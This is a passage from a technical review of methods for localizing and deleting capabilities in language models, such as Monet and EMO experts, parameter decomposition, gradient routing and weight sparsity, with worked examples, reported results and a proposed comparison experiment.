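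Both numbers are small, but the average includes the tokens where the node does its intended job. Suppose one token in a thousand is a closing quotation mark. A rise in loss of 0.147 on only those tokens gives the same average as a rise of 0.000147 on every token. The first would be a clean removal, while the second would be slight damage everywhere. A developer therefore needs to report the loss on the target tokens separately from the loss on the rest.

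### Deleting a cluster

A cluster is harder to test than a circuit because the search for clusters doesn't start from a task. Filan and colleagues' clustering score, for instance, doesn't measure what a network would lose without a given cluster.

The clearest deletion results come from the small game-playing agents of Soligo and colleagues, in which disabling a module cut movement along one axis by as much as 95 percent. They rated how cut off each module $C$ was by its isolation,

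$$I(C) = \frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}} + W_{\text{ext}}}$$

where $W_{\text{int}}$ is the total size of the weights inside the module and $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the total size of those that cross its boundary. A module with 8 units of weight inside and 2 crossing the boundary scores 0.8.

Deleting a highly isolated module should do less damage to the rest of the network, but modules will still share some information if the task requires it. In the game with two keys, both movement modules used the information about which key was correct, no matter how strong the connection penalty was. Deleting the part that supplies this information would harm both modules.

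A developer can't predict from such small agents what deleting a cluster from a language model would do. The deletion might cause broad damage, as in the modular addition network, where removing any one of the three modules harmed performance on the whole task.

### Deleting experts from Monet

A mixture of experts replaces each MLP in a transformer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router usually learns without being told what any expert is for. With only a few dozen experts, each tends to cover many unrelated things, so Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, trained models with 262,144 experts in every layer.

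Storing that many separate experts would take far too much memory. Monet instead builds each one from two halves. In one version of the design, expert $(i,j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

where $\sigma$ is the neurons' activation function and $b_i$ and $c_j$ are biases. There are 512 choices for the first half and 512 for the second, and $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$.

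To find the experts for a subject, the researchers compared how likely the router was to choose each expert across 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if its probability there was at least twice its probability on its next-highest subject. An expert with a probability of 4 percent on health and 1 percent on biology would count as a health expert, but one with 4 percent and 3 percent would be assigned to neither. This rule helps protect neighboring subjects during removal, but it leaves shared knowledge in place. On average, it assigned 2.2 percent of the experts to each subject.

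They then deleted one subject's experts at a time and tested the model on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. For comparison, they ran similar deletions on three other models. The table averages their published results over the 14 subjects, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | What they deleted | Drop on the removed subject | Drop on the other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
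| Monet | Experts assigned to the subject | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE, a standard mixture of experts | The expert most active on the subject | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dense model of Monet's size | Neurons active on the subject | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder | Features active on the subject | 4.2 | 4.0 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a trained model's activity as a longer list of features. The rewriting is imperfect, which seems to explain the last row, where performance drops almost equally on every subject whichever one the researchers remove.

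Monet's deletions were the most selective, but they removed little. Accuracy on the targeted subject fell by between 0.4 points, for a miscellaneous category, and 5.5 points, for chemistry. Some scores on other subjects rose by more than a point, so the smaller changes may be noise. A Monet model with 1.4 billion parameters answers about 35 percent of MMLU questions correctly, which is only about 10 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. The average drop of 2.7 points is therefore only about a quarter of the drop that complete removal would cause.

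The results for programming languages are stronger. The researchers trained a version of Monet on code and deleted the experts for one language at a time. They scored the model by pass@100, the share of problems that at least one of 100 attempts solves.

| Language removed | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
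| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

Programming languages differ in their keywords and punctuation, which should make their experts easier to separate than those for biology and medicine.

Park and colleagues also removed experts whose activity rose with the toxicity of the text, using scores from an automatic toxicity rater as labels. Deleting 4.1 percent of the experts lowered the probability of a toxic reply to a toxic prompt from 0.93 to 0.77, with no change in average performance on eight general benchmarks. Deleting 14.4 percent lowered the probability to 0.56 and reduced benchmark performance by about one point.

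Monet's experts are difficult to delete permanently because each half of an expert also belongs to 511 other experts, which erasing it would damage. A developer can stop the router from using that pair of halves, but the weights that computed the unwanted expert usually stay in the model. Anyone who has the model file could allow the pair again without retraining. This matters less if the developer keeps the file private and only lets people send requests to the model.

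### Keeping experts is a different test from deleting them

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, got experts to group by subject with much less architectural change. Their only hint to the model is where each document begins and ends. During training, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens in a document, picks the $d$ experts with the highest averages as a pool, and lets every token in the document choose only from the pool:

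$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the list of probabilities for token $t$. For example, suppose there are four experts, a pool of two and a document of three tokens, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.05, 0.05). The averages are about 0.37, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.18, so the pool contains the first two experts. Without the pool, the second token would have gone to the fourth expert, but now it goes to the second. Because text within a document tends to share a subject, experts that are often in the same pool come to handle similar subjects.

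The main model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, and was trained on a trillion tokens. To use it for one subject, a developer runs a few examples, ranks the experts by their average probability and keeps the highest-ranked ones. One worked example was enough to choose the experts well. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy on the chosen subject by about 1 percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. The same reductions lowered the accuracy of a standard mixture of experts by about 10 and 15 points.

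These results show that a small group of experts is enough for biology. They don't show that the other experts learned no biology, which a developer who wants to remove it needs to know. The other experts may have learned some, because Wang and colleagues drew the pool size for each document at random, from 8 to 127. An average biology document could therefore use about 68 experts, far more than the 32 that were enough. One further expert is always on and could learn some of every subject. The early layers also showed little division by subject, so deleting the experts used most for biology there would probably harm other subjects.

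As future work, Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups of experts to withhold biomedical knowledge, or to keep gambling and adult content out of products for children. They don't report trying it. The experiment would take few resources, because the model is public and needs no further training.

### Ordinary models already have separable parts

Special training is worthwhile only if it works better than what a developer can do with an ordinary model. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for separable abilities in six ordinarily trained models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

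For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance by

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the neuron's activations on the two problems and $m$ is how strongly the model favors one answer over the other. If a neuron's activation goes from 2 to 5 and $m$ falls by 0.1 for each unit, the estimated effect is −0.3. The researchers then took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair, and tested the model on a different task.

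| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the loss was 25.9 percent within a domain and 2.5 percent across domains. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average values gave similar results.

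This damage falls short of removal, since the models started with average scores of 81 to 85 percent and would still have solved more than half of the problems. The domains are also broad mental skills, so the result doesn't show that virology would separate from the rest of biology. But it does raise the standard for label-free training, because the loss within a domain was about ten times the loss outside it in models that nobody had trained to be modular.

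It also casts some doubt on Park and colleagues' comparison of Monet with a dense model. They chose the dense model's neurons by activity on a subject, but an active neuron may have no influence on the answer. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. With a better search, the dense model might have lost more performance on the chosen subject and less on the others, which would have narrowed Monet's lead. The ideal control would apply the same search to both models.

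### Erasing one completion from a finished model

A second way to edit an ordinary model, targeted parameter decomposition, breaks up its weights instead of selecting neurons. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each component in the sum detects one direction $V_c$ in its input and writes one direction $U_c$ to its output. The method looks for the few components that matter on some target text, and $\Delta$ holds everything else.

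Components can reproduce the model's behavior on the target and still change its behavior on other text when removed. Suppose a layer computes $3x_1 + 5x_2$, and the target text always gives $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the output is 3. A component that computes $3x_1$ and one that computes $3x_1 - 7x_2$ both reproduce this output. Deleting the first correctly leaves $5x_2$, but deleting the second leaves $12x_2$, which more than doubles the layer's response to text unrelated to the target. Vigouroux and Sharkey avoid this by also training the decomposition on general text and penalizing components that are active on it.

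They tried the method on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its embeddings. They searched for the components the model uses to complete two lines of Python, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The search found 248 components. Some mattered for only one line and others for both, including a few that were active at the start of every line of text.

Deleting the components specific to one line completely suppressed the model's completion of that line. On general text, the model's predictions hardly changed, with a KL divergence below 0.01. When Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated the search without general text, deleting any component they found had heavy side effects. They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, and the model then imported numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np".

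CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, was a harder target. In a four-layer model, 1,638 components were active on CSS, but many were also active on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't delete them all. They deleted only those that were often active on CSS and rarely on other text, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. This harmed the model's predictions for CSS and left those for other languages unchanged. The same overlap makes virology hard to remove, though CSS is a much easier subject.

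Vigouroux and Sharkey call the numpy completion a relatively easy target and expect factual knowledge to be harder to erase. They also warn that the search can miss a backup mechanism if the model has several ways to do the same thing. But the completion is about as narrow as the quotation-mark task in the weight-sparse model, and they erased it from an ordinary model without the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute that weight-sparse training requires. A developer who only wants to erase such a behavior has little reason to train a sparse model.

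### Whether the deleted capability would come back

Deletion after training looks fragile because it removes the parts that carried out the behavior but leaves the surrounding network, which learned to work with them. In the string-closing circuit, the embeddings still distinguish a single quotation mark from a double one, and the output layer can still produce either, so fine-tuning only has to rebuild the nine-edge link between them.

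How the developer makes the deletion permanent also affects relearning. Suppose a single neuron has incoming weight $u$ and outgoing weight $v$, so that $y = vux$, and both weights, the input and the target start at 1. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$ and the learning rate is 0.5. If the developer sets only $v$ to zero, its gradient is $(0-1) \times 1 = -1$, so one training step raises $v$ to 0.5 and restores half of the output. If they set both weights to zero, neither can change, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight. Setting both to zero is therefore an easy precaution, but it gives little protection, because other neurons can learn the same function and an attacker can reset the neuron's weights to small random values.

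It's unclear whether sparse training makes relearning easier or harder. A dense network may spread fragments of a concept over many neurons that also do other work, and any fragments that survive the deletion make relearning easier. A sparse network should leave fewer fragments, because it tends to keep each concept in fewer places. But a compact circuit may also be quick to rebuild. An attacker can also drop the sparsity constraint and let every absent weight grow, which gives them far more ways to restore the behavior than the original training had. A relearning test on a sparse model should therefore include this attack.

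Nobody appears to have run such a test. The main results for Soligo's agents, Monet, EMO, Han's neurons and targeted decomposition also don't include relearning. Routed models have roughly matched filtered ones in several relearning tests, so the lack of relearning tests here is the largest gap in the evidence for removal without labels.

A fairly easy first experiment could use the existing Python task of telling sets from strings. Researchers could train one weight-sparse model on code that never uses sets and another on all the code, then delete the second model's circuit for recognizing sets. After checking that the second model still handled strings, they could fine-tune both on the same few programs that use sets. If the second model learned much faster than the first, it must have retained some information about sets after the deletion.

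## Choosing between the two, or combining them

These methods come from different views of how much of a network anyone needs to understand. Cloud and colleagues want to control a short list of safety-critical properties and are content to leave the rest opaque. Gao and colleagues want to reverse engineer whole models, starting with small ones.

### Targeted or complete understanding

The argument for targeting is partly about efficiency. *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda by members of the team that developed gradient routing, argues that untargeted methods "pay a price for their generality". For example, a sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct all of a model's activity, including the parts irrelevant to safety. The agenda presents this disadvantage as an expectation, not a measured result. Weight sparsity does require far more compute than routing, but it produces legible circuits,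 which routing doesn't.

The drawbacks of generality may also depend on how much of it one keeps. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds an image or text classifier from a large pool of concepts found without labels, repeatedly adding the concept that best explains the classifier's remaining mistakes. Its classifiers used fewer concepts than other label-free ones and stayed close to the performance of an unrestricted model.

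The main objection to labels is that they cover only what someone thought to name. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to image classifiers built on fixed lists of concepts, which it says restrict discovery and introduce label bias.

The best reply is absorption, in which unlabeled material is localized along with related labeled material. Labels for "California", for example, also drew Oregon and Texas into the routed entry. The agenda suggests this could work on a much larger scale. Nobody could label every trace of information about human society, which runs through nearly all text, but routing a few "load-bearing" concepts might localize much of the rest. No published experiment has shown absorption on that scale. Absorption is also limited to material related to a label, so virology labels may catch an unlabeled paper on herpes,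 but they won't catch a tendency to deceive testers.

The main objection to sparse models is that they may never be competitive. Gao and colleagues agree that sparse models are unlikely to reach frontier capabilities, but hope to learn general lessons from small ones. If transformers of every size learn the same circuit patterns, a researcher who has seen a pattern in a small sparse model will know what to look for in a large dense one. Their evidence so far is preliminary. Sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens well or poorly, but they could still compute those predictions differently.

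A stronger reply is the narrow bridged model, a sparse model trained alongside a dense one on only the text where an important behavior shows up. The sparse model doesn't have to compete with the dense one because it is meant only to explain it. But someone has to choose the behavior, which gives up the main advantage of working without labels. Both approaches would then be targeted, though label-guided localization shapes the large model itself, while bridging builds a readable copy of part of it.

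Gao and colleagues also raise the worse possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. If so, complete understanding would be impossible. Deleting a routed region might still work, because it doesn't require a description of how the model does the task.

### Withholding virology from most users

Suppose a company wants to give vaccine researchers a model that knows virology and give everyone else a version that doesn't.

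The company can get usable labels cheaply by labeling text according to its source. Roland and colleagues, for example, took their virology text from Europe PMC, a repository of biomedical papers. Such labels miss the virology in textbooks and news stories, so the company should leave doubtful text unlabeled and rely on absorption.

GRAM saves compute by producing both versions in one training run. A company that never intends to offer virology has less reason to use GRAM, and may do better with filtering plus DETER's suppression steps.

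The company can't tolerate much damage to the model's medical knowledge, since ordinary users will ask about flu shots. Roland and colleagues found that removing a module increased loss mainly on a sparse set of domain-specific tokens. That is encouraging, but loss doesn't measure whether answers about flu shots got worse. When they gradually raised one module's output from zero to full strength, the capability returned to its normal level and core performance stayed the same. This might allow intermediate levels of access, but nobody has shown what a half-strength virology module would help someone do.

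The company is claiming that a capability is absent, so it needs strong proof. It should run a relearning test and compare the result with that of a filtered model, which was trained without the virology papers. *Selective modularity* points out that fine-tuning can teach a model something new, so quick relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was already there. The comparison largely answers this objection, because the filtered model is fine-tuned on the same data and is known to have started without that knowledge. The company should repeat the test after post-training, because the effect of post-training on the separation is unknown. It also has to guard the full model, since anyone who steals it gets the virology module too.

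Routing is the better choice here, since nobody has shown that a deletion after label-free training would last.

### Finding out how a model decides to refuse

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an existing chat model refuses requests because of what the user is trying to do or only because they contain alarming words.

After training, the researcher can easily collect labels by finding requests the model refuses and nearly identical ones it answers, but routing needs labels during training. The researcher could train a new model with refusal routed to a region, but that model might refuse in a different way from the one in question. The labels would also be hard to apply because, according to the agenda, text that reflects an abstract concept is full of other information the model ought to learn. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a bomb also teaches the model grammar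 and manners.

Training a weight-sparse chat model from scratch would cost too much. The researcher could begin with the search that Han and colleagues ran on trained models, using pairs of requests instead of pairs of problems. If the neurons it finds make no sense, the next step is to train a narrow bridged model on requests and refusals.

Damage to the sparse copy's other abilities, such as writing poetry, hardly matters because nobody will deploy it. But the researcher needs the copy to produce its refusals by the same mechanism as the original model.

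The proof should therefore be correct predictions about the original model. If the copy's circuit seems to trigger a refusal whenever "make" appears near "weapon", the original should refuse to help make a foam weapon for a school play and should answer a dangerous request that avoids both words. The researcher should also change the relevant node in the copy, carry the change across the bridge, and check that only the original's refusals change.

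Gao and colleagues have done this only for small pieces of Python syntax in a four-layer model. The label-free approach suits this question better, but it depends on refusal being simple enough to read, which is still uncertain.

### What the sparsity penalty did in the digit experiment

A developer can also use both approaches in one model. When Cloud and colleagues split the autoencoder's code between digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, they combined routing with two penalties. The loss was

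$$\ell = \ell_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.003\,\ell_{\text{size}} + 0.1\,\ell_{\text{correlation}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{size}}$ adds up the magnitudes of the 32 numbers in the code, and $\ell_{\text{correlation}}$ grows when numbers in the two halves vary together. Both penalties act on activity, not on connections, so this isn't weight sparsity.

The paper's appendix gives results with parts of the method removed. The table shows the reconstruction error of a certificate that sees only the bottom half. A clean split gives high error on 0 to 4 and low error on 5 to 9.

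| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without the correlation penalty | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing without penalties, separate decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Size penalty without routing, trained on 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Neither, trained on 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |

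Routing failed without penalties. With one decoder, the bottom half held little usable information about any digit, including the ones it was meant to encode, while with separate decoders it held information about every digit.

The last two rows suggest that the penalty matters because it makes the autoencoder drop unneeded information, and routing determines which information each half needs.

The penalty matters more in some models than in others. Cloud and colleagues also split a 100-class image classifier, and brief tests suggested that routing caused both the separation and a significant drop in accuracy, while the penalty only sharpened the separation. The size penalty in their story model was too weak to change the loss measurably. They consider separating the digits "unnatural" and therefore in need of heavy regularization. *Selective modularity* warns that such penalties may raise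 a model's final loss, and suggests trying penalties based on covariance instead.

### Reading only the routed region

The combination that takes the least work is to train with routing and then apply interpretability tools only to the routed region. *Selective modularity* recommends this because it leaves less of the network to search. The agenda adds that the labels affect training through the masks rather than the loss, so training doesn't reward the network for internal activity that merely looks right.

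A developer could go further and impose weight sparsity inside the region alone, which would limit the drawbacks of sparsity to a small part of the network. The size of the modules makes this difficult, though. Each GRAM module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49.2 million parameters. Keeping one in a thousand would leave about 49,000, whereas even the smallest of Gao's models in the scaling comparison had 0.9 million nonzero weights. Keeping one in ten would leave 4.9 million, but the module would then be much less sparse than the model that produced the string-closing circuit. The region would also still read from a dense residual stream, so a researcher could see that a neuron reads channels 12 and 800 without knowing what either channel means.

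Sparsity might weaken absorption too, if it makes the region learn more slowly. In the two-weight network, each routed step halved the error, so five steps reduced it from 0.7 to about 0.02. If each step removed only a tenth of the error, five steps would leave $0.7 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$. An unlabeled example would then raise $w_1$ by half the remaining error, about 0.21 instead of 0.01.

Routing could also indicate which modules to expect in ordinary networks. *Selective modularity* proposes treating induced modules as an upper bound on those researchers might discover. If researchers can't separate two functions even when they train for it, the separation is unlikely to arise by chance. The digit results fit this reasoning, since a split that needs routing and heavy penalties probably won't appear in an ordinary autoencoder. But the bound is loose, because a failure may only mean that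 the masks were poor or that the region was tied to the wrong axes. Saha and colleagues found functions that separated only after they rotated the axes.

In principle, enough labels could make a whole network readable, with one region per concept. But Cloud and colleagues suspect that naively localizing many concepts would cause high training loss. Roland and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Ghosal and colleagues that uses sparse masks to localize many individual facts, at a single model size.

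### A model with named and discovered concepts

The clearest working hybrid is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It fills in masked tokens block by block instead of always predicting the next one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a module placed just before the layer that scores the possible tokens. It divides the stream $h$ into three parts:

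$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Each $K_i$ is the direction of a concept named in advance, and $k_i$ is how active that concept is. The $U_j$ are directions the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 discovered ones.

The company's software produced the 33,000 names by extracting hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merging them into a standard list. It then trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens. Automatic extraction weakens the objection that labels cover only what someone thought of, though a concept still has to appear in the documents to get a name.

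A label applies to a chunk of text, not to a single token. If a concept has activation $k_t$ at token $t$, the model's probability that the concept appears somewhere in the chunk is

$$1 - \prod_t (1-k_t)$$

For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.928$. Training pushes the result toward 1 if the chunk has the label and toward 0 if it doesn't. Another penalty reduces the covariance between the named and discovered parts so that they don't duplicate each other, but it can't remove every overlap. For example, a number that is equally often −1, 0 or 1 has zero covariance with its square, even though it determines the square.

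Because token scores are linear in $h$, each concept's contribution to a score can be computed exactly. But $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, so the concepts and $\varepsilon$ would add up to $h$ even if the concepts were useless. The more important measure is how much of the prediction passes through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop $\varepsilon$ during training to reduce the model's reliance on it, and report that the share passing through the concepts rises with scale.

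A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. The objection fails at the last step, because changing $k_i$ does change the scores. It is stronger for earlier steps, where the layers below the module may already have determined the answer in ways the module doesn't reveal. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, an activation labeled "sports" may also carry hidden information about gender. They say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

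The overhead looks low. The module takes up 4 percent of the parameters, and the company reports average benchmark scores within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute.

Steerling-8B is less suited to removal. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes suppressing the concepts behind a harmful output while the model runs. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* calls this kind of intervention unlearning, but it leaves the weights unchanged. As with Monet, anyone who has the model file can undo the suppression. Virology knowledge may also pass through the discovered concepts or the remainder. The labels are assigned to directions at the end of the network and don't determine which parameters learn from virology text, so there is no region to delete.

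### The missing experiment

No published work appears to have combined routing with weight sparsity and compared the result with each method alone. The design below is the author's own proposal.

An experiment could compare the two methods and their combination by training four small transformers on the same Python code: an ordinary one, a routed one, a weight-sparse one, and one that is both routed and weight-sparse. As in the relearning test proposed for weight-sparse models, the forget set would be programs that use sets, which software can label reliably. Hiding a fifth of the labels from the routed models would test absorption. A dense and a sparse model trained on filtered data would serve as baselines for relearning.

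All four models should reach the same retain loss before any deletion. Making the dense models narrower is a better way to achieve this than stopping their training early, because leakage depends on how long the region has been trained. The compute each model used should appear beside its scores, since matching the losses hides the extra compute that sparsity requires.

After training, search all four models for the circuit that recognizes sets, using half of the test examples, and delete it. In fresh copies of the two routed models, delete the region instead. Then measure:

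- **Circuit size:** the nodes and edges needed to reach a fixed loss on the other half of the examples.
- **Side damage:** the rise in loss on retain code and on the string-closing and bracket tasks, before and after the same short repair.
- **Relearning:** the tokens of set code each model needs to match a model trained on everything, divided by the number its filtered counterpart needs. The sparse models should face the attack a second time with the sparsity limit lifted.

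A ratio shows whether the methods help each other. If $E$ is the number of edges in the circuit, then

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{both}}/E_{\text{sparse}}}{E_{\text{routed}}/E_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Suppose the circuits have 1,600 edges in the ordinary model, 1,200 in the routed one, 100 in the sparse one and 50 in the combined one. Routing removes a quarter of the circuits' edges when the weights are dense but half when they are sparse, so $R$ is about 0.67. A value below 1 means that routing shrinks circuits by a larger fraction when the weights are sparse.

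| Outcome | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| The routed model relearns as slowly as a filtered one, while the sparse model quickly recovers its deleted circuit | Labels, for removal |
| Deleting the sparse model's circuit does as little side damage and lasts as long as deleting a routed region | Label-free training, since developers could choose what to remove afterward |
| Routing alone shrinks circuits about as much as sparsity does, in nodes as well as edges | Labels, for inspection too |
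| The combined model matches the better single method on every score | Combining them |
| The combined model keeps more knowledge of sets outside its region than the dense routed model does | Routing the deployed model and studying a separate sparse copy |
| The ordinary model does as well as the rest under the same search | Neither method |

On existing evidence, routing should do better on relearning, and sparsity should produce smaller circuits. The combined model is much harder to predict. It could have a compact circuit in a known place, or its region could learn too slowly to absorb the unlabeled programs.
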